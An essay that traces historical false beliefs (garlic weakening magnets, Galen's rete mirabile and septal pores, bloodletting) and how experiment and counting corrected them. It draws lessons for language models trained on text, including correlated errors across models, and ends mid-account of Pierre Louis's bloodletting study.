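# Long-lived false beliefs, how experience corrected them, and what they imply for machines that learn from text

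## How false beliefs are passed on and what can correct them

From about 100 AD until well into the seventeenth century, educated people learned from books that garlic takes away a magnet's power to attract iron. The belief is false, and anyone with a nail, a clove of garlic and a loadstone (a naturally magnetic rock) can show it. *Magnets and garlic* (Sander, 2020) traces the belief through works on medicine, minerals, astrology and theology. The earliest surviving mention is in *Convivial Questions*, where the Greek writer Plutarch already treated it as common knowledge. In December 1683, a Mr Harris told the Oxford Philosophical Society that he had tried onion juice on a magnet and that the magnet still worked.

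This belief did little harm, but others did a great deal. For centuries physicians bled people with fevers because humoral theory attributed illness to an imbalance among four fluids of the body. How do such beliefs last among intelligent and well-read people, and what corrects them? The question now also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn mostly from text, and during much of their training they cannot test any of it. Some researchers claim that such a model needs experience of its own before it can be more accurate than its sources. The history of human error is one place to look for evidence on this claim.

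### A claim copied from book to book

The garlic effect probably began with a misreading. Around 77 AD the Roman encyclopedist Pliny wrote in his *Natural History* that the magnet attracts iron and another stone drives it away. The Latin for "another" in that sentence is *alio*, and "garlic" in the same grammatical case is *allio* or, in the spelling Pliny usually preferred, also *alio*. A reader who took the word for garlic would have concluded that garlic makes a magnet repel iron. Sander regards this as the most plausible origin but admits that it is unproven. The three manuscripts he sampled all have *alio*, the earliest edition he cites with *allio* dates from 1507, and there is no direct evidence that Plutarch had read Pliny.

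After that, the claim spread mostly because compilers of herbals and books on stones copied it from older books and from each other. Philosophers supplied explanations. Averroes, in the twelfth century, held that garlic changes the composition of the magnet's matter, and the Jesuit Franciscus Toletus attributed the effect to the "heat" of garlic. Physicians and preachers used the claim in analogies, which kept it circulating among people who had no particular interest in magnets. Sander thinks this partly explains why the belief lasted so long.

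### Testimony

Testimony is what a learner takes from the speech or writing of others without checking it. Philosophers disagree about its exact boundaries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two definitions. Under C. A. J. Coady's strict definition, people testify only if they are competent to state the matter truly. Jennifer Lackey's looser one says that hearers receive testimony whenever they reasonably take an act of communication to convey information. The looser definition suits books better, since their authors may be incompetent or copying others.

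Nobody can do without testimony. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, points out that even the belief that the earth is round almost always rests on the word of others, and so does knowing one's own birthday. The philosopher David Hume, quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), thought that there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". To find out whether testimony about history, medicine and biology is generally reliable, a person would have to confirm many facts in each subject, and few people have the time or the means. Asking others whether a source is trustworthy does not help much, because Bill's word that Alice is honest is itself testimony, and somebody must then vouch for Bill.

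Philosophers disagree about when a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker. Reductionists, who follow Hume, say the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Their opponents, who follow Thomas Reid, say the hearer may believe the speaker unless there is some reason for doubt. The first rule seems too strict for three-year-olds, who cannot yet have good grounds for trusting their parents, and the second seems to allow belief in any anonymous blogger. Neither rule would have done much to prevent belief in the garlic effect, because sixteenth-century readers had fair grounds for trusting the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who repeated the claim, and most had heard nothing against it.

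A reasonable person can pass on an error, because people copy false sentences the same way they copy true ones. Some traditions have checked how reports were passed on. Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did, accepted a report only after examining each link in the chain of people who had handed it down, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This can catch a corrupted report, but it offers less protection against a first witness who was wrong. In the garlic case, even catching the corruption was not enough. The seventeenth-century physician Fortunio Liceti spotted the misreading of Pliny but went on defending the effect because other ancient authors vouched for it.

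### Contact with the world

Contact with the world means any experiment, measurement or practical failure whose outcome does not depend on what people believe. In an experiment, somebody changes something to see what happens, as Harris did when he put onion juice on his magnet. In a measurement, somebody records a quantity, such as the weight of iron a magnet can hold. A practical failure happens when people rely on a belief for some purpose other than testing it, and what they try does not work. The fifth book of *Pantagruel* (1564), a comic novel attributed to François Rabelais, describes a temple door that opens when cords lift garlic away from two magnets. Anyone who tried to build such a door would have found that the magnets pull just as hard with the garlic in place.

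Direct experience can mislead. An anonymous writer in a Danzig science journal suggested in 1736 that the belief had started when somebody stored a magnet next to garlic, found that it had lost its strength, and blamed the garlic. To avoid that mistake, the owner would have needed a controlled comparison, with some magnets stored with garlic and others stored in the same way without it. Some beliefs also discourage people from testing them. According to the magazine Distillations, the lore about garlic gave rise to a rumour that sailors were forbidden to eat garlic or onions in case they spoiled the compass. A crew that obeyed such a rule would have seen the compass keep working and had no reason to doubt the rule.

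Even people who ran the test could explain away the result. The medieval physician Pietro d'Abano failed to observe the effect and suggested that the magnet might first have to lie in goat's blood for a whole day. Antoine Mizauld, who also tried it and denied the effect in 1566, wondered whether Egyptian garlic might be stronger, which would save Ptolemy's reputation. Alexander Ross said much the same in 1652 about ancient garlic in general. Sander does not consider this objection irrational, and a single trial shows only how one clove affected one magnet.

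The refutation eventually spread, largely by copying. Gerolamo Cardano denied that garlic weakens magnets in a popular book of 1554. Giambattista della Porta devoted a chapter to disproving the effect in 1589 and claimed to have tested it himself, though he drew his material on magnets from a manuscript by Leonardo Garzoni and repeated the old claim elsewhere in the same work. Three later authors then rejected the effect on della Porta's authority alone, so their correct belief also rested on testimony. Reports of experience are no safer than other reports. In 1615 Alessandro degli Angeli wrote that garlic weakens the magnet "as we learn from daily experience".

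### Independent and shared errors

A reader who cannot test a claim can count the people who make it. The count is stronger evidence if those people make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 101 witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 60% of the time, and that they err independently. The probability that the majority is right is about 98%, compared with about 75% for eleven such witnesses and 65% for three. The figure for 101 witnesses is the sum, over every k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k witnesses out of 101.

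Now suppose that one witness saw the event and the other hundred copied that witness's account. All 101 agree, but the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The first calculation is a case of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for it. The voters must be right or wrong independently of one another, and each must be right more than half the time. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If the voters are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, and with 101 voters it is right in about 2% of cases.

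People's judgments are rarely independent, even when they never speak to each other. Anything that influences many of them at once, such as the same evidence or the same theory, tends to make them right together and wrong together. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in a courtroom. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 101 people study the same document and make up their own minds. There is an 80% chance that the document is sound, in which case each reader has a 70% chance of being right. Otherwise it is misleading, and each has a 20% chance. Overall, each reader has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is almost always right when the document is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it has an 80% chance of being right, and adding a thousand readers would not improve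 that.

Pooling sources tends to cancel independent errors, which are mistakes made separately in different sources. It does not remove a shared error, which many sources contain because their writers copied it or reasoned from the same false theory. The Protestant pastor Johann Mathesius encountered a shared error in 1562, while preparing a sermon to miners that compared Christ to a magnet and listed garlic among the things that spoil the attraction. He read the mineralogist Georg Agricola's chapter on magnets and asked an astronomer to check the science, but neither of them knew that anyone had disproved the garlic effect.

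### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the model over a huge amount of text. At each point, it adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic lists the sources of this text as publicly available material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Pretraining produces a model that predicts how text continues. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a manual on the later stages of training, describes how such a model may respond to "What is the capital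 of France?" with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

At this stage, only text can correct the model's errors. If a passage says that a magnet rubbed with garlic loses its power, the training program raises the probability of the word "power", whether or not garlic has this effect. A large enough body of text will also contain refutations and reports of experiments, so the model learns indirectly from other people's contact with the world, but it cannot run an experiment itself when two passages disagree.

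Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant, and Verma divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction exercise on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good answers. Like the pretraining text, these are testimony, and Verma notes that perfect imitation can at best make the model as good as the demonstrator. In preference tuning, people compare two of the model's own answers and pick the better one. Often a smaller network learns to predict their choices and scores answers in their place. Anthropic uses crowd workers to make these comparisons. The workers' judgments come from outside the pretraining text and can contradict the model, but they depend on what the workers believe, so a rater who accepted what Ptolemy wrote about garlic would mark down the correct answer.

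In the third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose this method because all their tasks allowed an unambiguous check, which let them avoid a learned judge whose noise might overwhelm the training signal. When the model writes a program that crashes, that is a fully practical failure, because the crash doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Other checks do depend on what people believe. To grade a factual question, the checking program compares the model's answer with a stored one that a person took from some source. If the stored answer were Ptolemy's, training would instil belief in the garlic effect. A check can also measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's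 runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly matching answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

A user who doubts one model might ask several, in the spirit of Condorcet. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how far models err separately. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Some of this may come from faulty answer keys, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Still, later work on other material points the same way:

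- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. Fifteen independent models that were each right 80% of the time would have scored above 99%.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though that figure comes from other research.
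- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looked at models that grade other models' answers, and found judges from different companies about as correlated as judges from the same one. Kim and colleagues had found somewhat more agreement within a company.

None of these results isolates the cause. Two obvious candidates are overlapping training text and questions with tempting wrong answers, which would also mislead people.

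After training, a model can use tools. A search engine gives it more testimony, while a program it writes may fail when run, and measurements may not fit its guess. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 received RNA sequences with scores from a laboratory measurement it knew nothing about, and had to predict the scores of further sequences and design better ones. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a later model, describes engineering work that runs for days, in which the model builds controls and flags results that do not reproduce. With suitable equipment, a model can in principle make all three kinds of contact with the world. What it finds affects its work on the current task, but its weights do not change unless the developers train it further on the results.

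## Humoral medicine and Galen's anatomy

Humoral theory was much harder to give up than the belief that garlic weakens magnets, because doctors used it to diagnose and treat patients. According to the encyclopedia entry *humours*, Western medicine relied on it for over 2,000 years. The theory came with an anatomy taken mostly from Galen of Pergamon (129 to about 216 AD), a Greek physician who treated gladiators and then Roman emperors. Between 1521 and 1628, anatomists found that parts of this anatomy do not exist in humans, but doctors went on bleeding and purging their patients until well into the nineteenth century.

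### Four fluids and their opposites

The version of the theory that became standard comes from *On the Nature of Man*, a Greek treatise of about 400 BC. It belongs to the Hippocratic Corpus, a collection by many writers that ancient readers attributed to Hippocrates of Kos. According to the treatise, the body contains blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. People are healthy when the four are well mixed and in the right proportions, and they feel pain when there is too much or too little of one, or when one separates from the rest. *Funny medicine*, a short history from the vaccine alliance Gavi, contrasts this idea of illness as imbalance with the idea of separate diseases with separate causes.

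Later physicians gave each humour a pair of qualities and linked it to an element, a season and a type of character:

| Humour | Qualities | Element | Season | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | hot, wet | air | spring | sanguine |
| Yellow bile | hot, dry | fire | summer | choleric |
| Black bile | cold, dry | earth | autumn | melancholic |
| Phlegm | cold, wet | water | winter | phlegmatic |

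Three of these fluids are real. Blood and phlegm are easy to see, and the gall bladders of animals contain yellow bile. Doctors inferred the existence of the fourth, black bile, from illnesses that changed skin colour. It was supposedly the heavier part of the bile. Some early writers counted water as a humour instead of black bile, and the Hippocratic texts do not agree on how many humours there are. According to Explore Galen's *Hippocrates and the humors*, Galen believed that *On the Nature of Man* contained the genuine teaching of Hippocrates. His opinion helped to settle the number at four.

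Doctors treated a complaint with its opposite. A winter cough that brought up phlegm was considered cold and wet, so the doctor prescribed something warming and drying, such as pepper. For a fever, he prescribed cool drinks and a thin diet. If a patient was thought to have too much of a humour, the doctor removed some by opening a vein or giving drugs that caused vomiting or emptied the bowels. Galen graded drugs in four degrees of heat, cold, dryness and moisture, so that a doctor could match the strength of the remedy to the strength of the complaint. When Toletus blamed the "heat" of garlic for its supposed effect on magnets, he was using the same qualities.

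### Why no single patient could refute it

Doctors had many ways to fit the theory to a case. They believed each person had a natural mixture of humours, called the temperament, which shifted with age and the season. They also considered the "non-naturals", which included air, food, sleep, exercise and the emotions. Two people with the same fever might therefore need different treatment.

Suppose a doctor bleeds a man with a fever. If the fever is lower the next day, the doctor concludes that he has removed the excess. If it stays high, he can say that he took too little blood. If the man grows weaker, he can say that a heavy meal or a fright upset the balance again, and if the man dies, that the family sent for help too late. None of these explanations is silly, and modern doctors also talk about low doses and late diagnoses. But nobody could measure how much yellow bile a patient had, so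 nobody could find out which explanations were wrong.

Most people with ordinary fevers get better without treatment, which makes useless treatments look effective. A doctor who bled all his fever patients never saw what would have happened if he hadn't.

### Galen in Greek, Arabic and Latin

By the sixth century, teachers in Alexandria were teaching medical students a fixed course of Galen's books in Greek. In ninth-century Baghdad, the translator Hunayn ibn Ishaq listed 129 works by Galen, most of which he or his colleagues had translated into Syriac or Arabic. Ibn Sina, whom Europeans called Avicenna, organised Galen's medicine into an encyclopedia, the *Canon of Medicine*, in the early eleventh century. Gerard of Cremona translated it into Latin in the twelfth century, and European universities taught from it for hundreds of years. Galen's own books reached Europe more slowly. Christie's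 *Arguing with the Ancients* describes an irregular supply of translations, some by way of Arabic and Syriac. By 1490, when the first collected edition was printed in Venice, readers had to separate the genuine works from mistranslations and forgeries.

A student in 1400 could find that Galen, Avicenna and his own professor agreed about the human body. Their agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because Avicenna and the professor had learned most of their anatomy from Galen and shared his errors.

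Mondino de' Liuzzi dissected an executed woman at Bologna in 1315, and within a few decades the large Italian universities required candidates for a doctorate in medicine to attend dissections. *The role of Vesalius and his contemporaries* (Xiang and Venkatesan, 2022) describes how a professor usually sat above the table and read Galen aloud while someone else, often a barber-surgeon, did the cutting. If the body did not match the text, the professor pronounced the body abnormal. According to *Post-Mortem Pedagogy*, some blamed the dead person's sinfulness. *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation* relates that in the sixteenth century the Paris anatomist Jacques Dubois suggested that Galen had been right and that human anatomy had changed in the twelve centuries since. Because professors could explain away discrepancies like this, they used dissections to illustrate Galen's anatomy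 and were unlikely to correct it.

Galen dissected a great deal himself and told his pupils to look for themselves, but he had no human bodies to dissect, so he used animals, including oxen, sheep, monkeys, dogs, cats, squirrels and dormice (Vons and Velut, 2014, *Introduction to Book I*). Vons and Velut also report that Andreas Vesalius, the most famous anatomist of the sixteenth century, thought Galen's descriptions generally fit the animals and later readers had wrongly applied them to people. This was generous to Galen, who thought he was describing people too. Elsewhere, Vesalius wrote that Galen "was deluded by his dissection of ox brains" (English translation in Today in Science History's *Plexus Quotes*). On either account, some of the errors began as correct observations of animals, and a student who checked them by opening the head of an ox would have found what Galen described.

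### The net at the base of the brain

In sheep and oxen, the arteries that supply the brain split into a dense network of fine vessels at the base of the skull, called the *rete mirabile* (Latin for "wonderful net"). Healthy humans do not have one. According to Pranghofer (2009), in *It could be Seen more Clearly in Unreasonable Animals than in Humans*, Galen believed that the net held back the "vital spirit" in blood from the heart long enough to refine it into "animal spirit", which people needed to reason and move. On this theory, a person without a net could not think, so anatomists had a strong reason to expect one in every human head.

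Berengario da Carpi, who taught surgery at Bologna, looked for Galen's net harder than anybody before him. *Berengario da Carpi and the Renaissance of Brain Anatomy* (Parent, 2019) translates his 1521 account. He had dissected more than a hundred heads, almost all of them to look for the net. He had often seen and touched a tangle of vessels on either side of the pituitary gland, and he conceded that this might be what Galen meant. But Galen had said that the arteries divide into the net as soon as they come up through the base of the skull. To test this, Berengario put a thin probe into the large arteries near the optic nerves and pushed it downwards. It slid all the way to the bone, where a net would have stopped it sooner.

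Berengario concluded that Galen had imagined the net without ever seeing it and that everyone since had taken his word for it. He was probably right about the followers, but Galen had seen the net in animals. Berengario also kept the theory that had made the net seem necessary. In a shorter handbook, he denied more firmly that humans have the net and moved the production of animal spirit to the small arteries of the pia mater, the thin membrane that covers the brain. He argued that nature does not use many parts where a few will do.

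Vesalius became professor at Padua at 23 and published a drawing of the human net in 1538. Five years later, in *De humani corporis fabrica* ("On the Fabric of the Human Body"), he denied that humans have it. He admitted that he had been so afraid of seeming unable to find the net that he had used a sheep's head to show his audience "something I had never found in a human one" (English text in Pearce, 2017, in *Vesalius*).

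It is not clear what Vesalius believed at the time. Baldasar Heseler, a student who took notes at his demonstrations in Bologna in 1540, recorded that Vesalius showed the net in a sheep's head and, ten demonstrations later, in a human one. Pranghofer concludes that Vesalius still firmly believed in it. The confession suggests that he had doubts and hid them, in which case he may have pointed to some ordinary vessels and called them the net. He had certainly found it hard to contradict Galen. In a letter of 1539, he wrote that he was almost as afraid to argue about Galen's authority as to doubt the immortality of the soul. *Life and Writings of Vesalius*, an older biography, says that he at first distrusted his own eyes and lectured on Galen three times without mentioning the errors. Whatever his reasons, the students came away with a false belief that seemed to be supported by their own observation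 as well as by Galen.

Parent writes that all the prominent anatomists after Vesalius either denied the human net or thought it insignificant. Pranghofer went through the handbooks of the next two centuries and found a good deal of support for it:

- Andreas Laurentius had no doubt that people have a net, and his handbook went through eleven editions between 1599 and 1628. His illustration of it derived from the one in the *Fabrica*, which Vesalius had drawn detached from the brain as part of his argument against the human net.
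- Johann Vesling's handbook of 1641 had sixteen editions. He kept the net in humans but admitted that it was easier to see in "unreasonable animals".
- Thomas Willis, writing in Oxford in 1664, allowed it only to people "of a slender wit". Ordinary human brains, he thought, needed a broad channel of blood. He found that horses have no net either and put this down to the nobility of the horse.
- In 1695 the English physician Henry Ridley wrote that he had never failed to find it in a human head.

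From the middle of the seventeenth century, anatomists injected coloured fluid or wax into the arteries, which revealed many small branches at the base of the brain. Some took these branches for the net, while others saw them as proof that there was none, because they looked so unlike the traditional descriptions. In 1690, a reader who went by the majority of the leading handbooks would probably still have concluded, wrongly, that humans have the net. By 1720, two centuries after Berengario examined a hundred heads, the Dutch anatomist Frederik Ruysch was calling the human net a fable and, as Pranghofer notes, using it to warn against applying findings in animals to people.

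### The pores in the wall of the heart

Galen's other mistake was to think that blood seeps through the septum, the thick wall of muscle between the two sides of the heart. He held that the liver makes blood from food, that some of this blood enters the right side of the heart, and that the body eventually uses it all up. He knew that the left side and the arteries also contain blood, and to explain how it got there, he supposed that the septum had pores too small to see. Blood that passed through them mixed with air from the lungs and became rich in vital spirit. Dissectors could not refute him by failing to find the pores, because he had already said they were invisible.

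Ibn al-Nafis, a physician from Damascus who worked in Cairo, rejected the pores around 1242 in a commentary on the anatomy in Avicenna's *Canon*. He wrote that the septum has neither the visible openings that some people believed in nor the invisible ones that Galen supposed. Since blood must still reach the left side of the heart, he concluded, correctly, that it travels through the lungs and mixes with air on the way. He said that religious law and his own compassion had kept him from dissecting, and historians disagree about whether he had looked inside any animals. If he had not, he corrected Galen largely by reasoning from other people's descriptions.

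His argument had little effect. Teachers in the Islamic world and Europe continued to use the *Canon*, including its account of the pores, and historians know of no Latin translation of the passage from the period. Historians noticed the passage only after 1924, when an Egyptian doctor, Muhyi al-Din al-Tatawi, came across a manuscript in Berlin.

In Europe, belief in the pores lasted almost four more centuries after Ibn al-Nafis. Even Leonardo da Vinci, who dissected human bodies, drew small pores in the septum. Vesalius looked for them and found none, but accounts differ on what he concluded. Xiang and Venkatesan say that he confirmed their absence in the second edition of the *Fabrica*, while the German history *From the anatomical teaching dissection to tuition at the bedside* says that he never committed himself. *The Heart Renaissance* says that he continued to believe that the liver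 makes the blood and the body consumes it. His former colleague Realdo Colombo then argued, as Ibn al-Nafis had, that the blood goes through the lungs.

In *On The Motion Of The Heart And Blood In Animals* (1628), the English physician William Harvey made the fullest attack on the idea that blood soaks through the heart's septum. He wrote that the septum is denser than any part of the body except bone and sinew. Both sides of the heart contract and relax together, so neither can suck blood out of the other. The septum also has its own artery and vein, which it would hardly need if blood were soaking through it.

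Laurentius, who believed in the net, reported a patient who had fainting fits, felt better after passing foul urine, and later died. Doctors opened the body and found the same kind of fluid in the chest and the left side of the heart, which Laurentius boasted he had predicted. He thus accepted that pus could travel from the chest through the pulmonary vein to the left side of the heart. Harvey wondered why it had not occurred to Laurentius that blood might take the same route.

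### Harvey's calculation

If the body used up its blood, the liver would have to replace everything the heart pumped out. Harvey calculated that amount. He had found more than two ounces of blood in the left side of the heart in a dead body, and he considered capacities from one and a half to three ounces for the living heart. He supposed that each beat drives out between an eighth and a quarter of this, and that valves keep it from flowing back. He assumed that the heart beats a thousand times in half an hour, though he knew that in some people it beats two to four thousand times.

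The blood that leaves the heart in half an hour is the amount per beat multiplied by the number of beats. Harvey used apothecaries' weights, with eight drachms to the ounce and twelve ounces to the pound:

| Blood per beat | Blood in 1,000 beats |
|---|---|
| 1 drachm | 10 pounds 5 ounces |
| 2 drachms | 20 pounds 10 ounces |
| half an ounce | 41 pounds 8 ounces |
| 1 ounce | 83 pounds 4 ounces |

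The first row's one drachm per beat is less than the smallest amount Harvey's own assumptions allow, since an eighth of one and a half ounces is one and a half drachms. Even at one drachm, the heart would pump 500 pounds of blood in a day, or about 187 kilograms, and no one eats enough to make that much. Harvey also claimed that the heart always pumps more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains. At one drachm per beat it would fall somewhat short, pumping 10 pounds 5 ounces, or about 3.9 kilograms, while an adult has roughly five litres of blood. It would pump five litres in about 40 minutes, and Harvey himself allowed that pumping all the blood might take an hour or even a day. He had measured the blood of sheep and found no more than four pounds in the whole animal. At a third of a drachm per beat, a sheep's heart would pump about three and a half pounds in a thousand beats.

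Harvey therefore reasoned that the same blood must be going round, because otherwise the veins would run dry and the arteries would burst. His figures were far too low. A resting adult's heart pumps about 70 millilitres per beat and beats about 70 times a minute, which comes to nearly 150 litres in half an hour, some forty times Harvey's lowest estimate. The higher figure strengthens his argument, because food would have to supply even more blood.

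Harvey could not see how the blood got from the arteries to the veins. He supposed that in the lungs it passed through "hidden porosities", so like Galen he relied on passages that nobody had observed. He had a better reason than Galen, because his measurements implied that the blood must get across somehow, and the valves kept it from flowing back the way it had come. Marcello Malpighi saw the connecting vessels, the capillaries, under a microscope in 1661.

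Harvey also quoted Galen at length on the valves of the heart, for those "who admit nothing unless upon authority". He used Galen's observation that if someone cuts an artery, all the blood in the body may drain out within half an hour, and added that butchers could drain an ox in half that time.

### Why the treatments survived

None of these men set out to abolish humoral medicine. In the preface to the *Fabrica*, translated in Stanford University's *Andreas Vesalius (1514-1564)*, Vesalius still described medicine as supplying what the body lacks and removing what it has in excess. Harvey wrote that the speed of the circulation depends on a person's temperament and on the non-naturals, and that blood returns to the heart to recover its heat and spirits. In a later book, he called bloodletting the foremost of the general remedies.

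They could think this way because few treatments depended on the parts of Galen that they had refuted. No doctor treated the pores, and Berengario had found another place where the animal spirit could be made. The circulation of the blood should have caused more trouble for bloodletting. Doctors had long argued about which vein to open for a pain in the side, and Vesalius's letter of 1539 contributed to that debate. If all the blood passes through the heart in less than an hour, the choice of vein can hardly matter much. But a doctor could accept this and still bleed his patients to relieve overfull vessels.

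The new anatomy also gave doctors no replacement for humoral treatments. Harvey had explained where the blood goes, but not why people get fevers or how to cure them. The main rival explanation of epidemics, bad air, fitted easily into humoral theory, which already held that air affected the balance of the humors. A doctor who gave up bleeding would have had to tell a frightened family that he could do very little.

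The greatest difficulty was probably that treatments are harder to test than anatomy. Berengario could look for the net in one head after another, and Harvey could weigh the blood of a sheep. But a patient who recovers after being bled looks the same whether the bleeding helped, did nothing or slowed the recovery. To tell which, a doctor needs a controlled comparison with patients who were bled less or not at all. Doctors made few such comparisons for bleeding until the nineteenth century.

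## Bloodletting and the counts that discredited it

For about two thousand years, doctors bled patients and then watched them recover or die. They had far more experience to learn from than Berengario, who needed another head to dissect each time he looked for Galen's net, but few of them concluded that bleeding did no good. The evidence against it came mostly from a handful of people who compared groups of patients, and some of their comparisons were badly flawed.

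### What a doctor could learn at the bedside

Natural recovery can hide a treatment's harm. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people with pneumonia, a lung infection, would survive without treatment, and that bleeding kills five more. A doctor who bleeds all 100 sees 75 recover. He can't tell that 80 would have survived without bleeding, because he has no untreated patients for comparison. If he treats 20 such patients a year, bleeding adds one death on average, but chance alone can easily move the yearly total by two in either direction.

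Families usually sent for the doctor when the patient was getting worse, so a natural recovery tended to come after the bleeding and looked like its result. Bleeding also had visible effects. According to Warner's *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy* (1980), it slowed the pulse, lowered the temperature and relaxed delirious patients enough for them to sleep. A doctor who saw these effects had good evidence that he had changed something, but they were a poor guide to whether the patient would be alive in two weeks.

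Most doctors also relied on memory. A doctor who believed in bleeding would remember the dying patient who rallied after it, and could use humoral theory to explain away the deaths. In *Medical Essays*, the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes complained that the lessons of medical experience had always been poured "into buckets full of holes". He thought that only complete records and arithmetic could keep those lessons from being lost.

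### Al-Razi's two groups

Around 900, the Persian physician Abu Bakr al-Razi bled one group of patients and deliberately left another unbled to settle his doubts. The patients had pain and heaviness in the head and neck, watering eyes, insomnia, exhaustion and a dislike of light, and he expected people with these symptoms to develop "brain fever", an illness much like meningitis. Everyone in the unbled group developed it, so he recommended bleeding.

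Modern doctors do not think that bleeding prevents or cures meningitis, so al-Razi probably reached a false conclusion by a sensible method. He did not record how many patients he had or how he chose whom to bleed. If he bled those who looked strong enough to stand it, as a careful doctor might, the others were sicker from the start. He also diagnosed brain fever himself, and knowing whom he had bled could have biased his judgment.

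The historian Peter Pormann looked for similar comparisons in the *Comprehensive Book*, about 1.1 million words of al-Razi's notes that his students published after his death. He found no others, as he reports in *Concepts of patient groups in 10th century Iraq and Persia*, published in the James Lind Library, an online history of how people have tested treatments. Al-Razi usually wrote only that he had given a remedy to a group of patients and that they got better, as he did about aloe for stomach disorders. He could be sceptical, and the library's *Al-Razi and Islamic medicine in the 9th century* quotes his comment on a gout remedy that supposedly worked within the hour: "I need to verify this". But Pormann warns against treating him as an early statistician because of one passage.

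The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont (1578–1644), who opposed bleeding, suggested a way to avoid the problem of unequal groups. *The ‘bloody Moloch’* describes his challenge to the followers of Galen. They would treat one group of fever patients with bleeding and purging, he would treat another without either, and the two sides would cast lots to divide the patients. There is no record that anyone accepted.

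### Benjamin Rush in Philadelphia

Benjamin Rush was one of the best-known physicians in the United States when yellow fever struck Philadelphia in 1793. He gave his patients powders to empty the bowels, then took eight or ten ounces of blood, or more if the pulse stayed full. On 10 September, he wrote in his notebook that he had seen or prescribed for a hundred patients that day, and he thanked God that he had "lost none". *Experiment versus Authority* (Thomas, 1969) quotes this entry to show how certain Rush was.

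The entry is weak evidence, even if accurate. It covers a single day, so a patient who died later that week still counts as a success. Yellow fever often eases for a day or so before it turns deadly, and most people who catch it recover naturally. Rush had no unbled patients for comparison, and Thomas found no sign that he ever thought of testing his method. Rush called his success "the triumph of a principle in medicine". When he caught the disease, he had himself bled and purged and survived, but his sister and three of his apprentices died.

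Some other doctors called his practices "murderous" and his doses "fit for a horse", according to *The history of bloodletting*, but criticism only made him more insistent. George Washington's death in 1799 started another quarrel about bleeding. His three physicians had given him emetics and laxatives for a fever and throat infection and had taken five to seven pints of blood in sixteen hours (Hektoen International, 2021). The later diagnosis is epiglottitis, a swelling that can block the windpipe, so he might well have died anyway. Neither his case nor a hundred patients on a single day could settle whether bleeding worked.

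### Lesassier Hamilton's soldiers

Lesassier Hamilton described a much better comparison in his 1816 Edinburgh medical thesis on camp fever, *Dissertatio Medica Inauguralis De Synocho Castrensi*. He had been an army surgeon in the war against Napoleon in Spain and Portugal. He wrote that he and two colleagues had admitted 366 sick soldiers in rotation, so that each treated a third, and that all the men had received much the same care and comforts. Hamilton and a Mr Anderson never used a lancet to open a vein, while the third surgeon bled his patients.

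Each surgeon had 122 men. Anderson lost two (about 2%), Hamilton lost four (3%) and the third surgeon lost 35 (29%). Chance could not plausibly produce such a gap. Rotation, if the surgeons kept to it, would also have prevented them from choosing the healthier men. But only the third surgeon bled his patients, and he may have been worse than the others in some other way.

Hamilton's trial may never have happened. Lisa Rosner, who wrote his biography from his papers, concluded that it is "almost certainly a fabrication". His very detailed diaries do not mention it, and he was unreliable in his dealings with his creditors and his wife. The papers survive because his wife's solicitor deposited them in Edinburgh during a divorce case.

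In the James Lind Library's *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting*, Iain Milne and Iain Chalmers see no strong reason to disbelieve Hamilton. They point out that Anderson did serve in the war and that Hamilton was an obsessive record-keeper. He noted the age, disease, diet and treatment of every patient, demanded returns from his hospitals by seven each morning, and won a public commendation for his administration. But a man who recorded so much would surely have recorded this trial, so it seems safer not to use it as evidence about bleeding. Milne and Chalmers add that even an invented trial would be interesting, because Hamilton must have expected his examiners to find rotation and equal care convincing.

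The account appears at the end of a Latin thesis and had no known influence. Historians began to study it only after an archivist catalogued his papers in 1987.

### Louis's 77 patients

Many Paris doctors in the 1820s followed François Broussais, who taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ. They put leeches on the skin over the organ, and France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833 alone. Pierre Louis doubted the theory. He had spent years at La Charité hospital, where he kept careful notes on patients and performed many autopsies. In 1828 he published an article that used these records to examine bleeding, and in 1835 he expanded it into a book.

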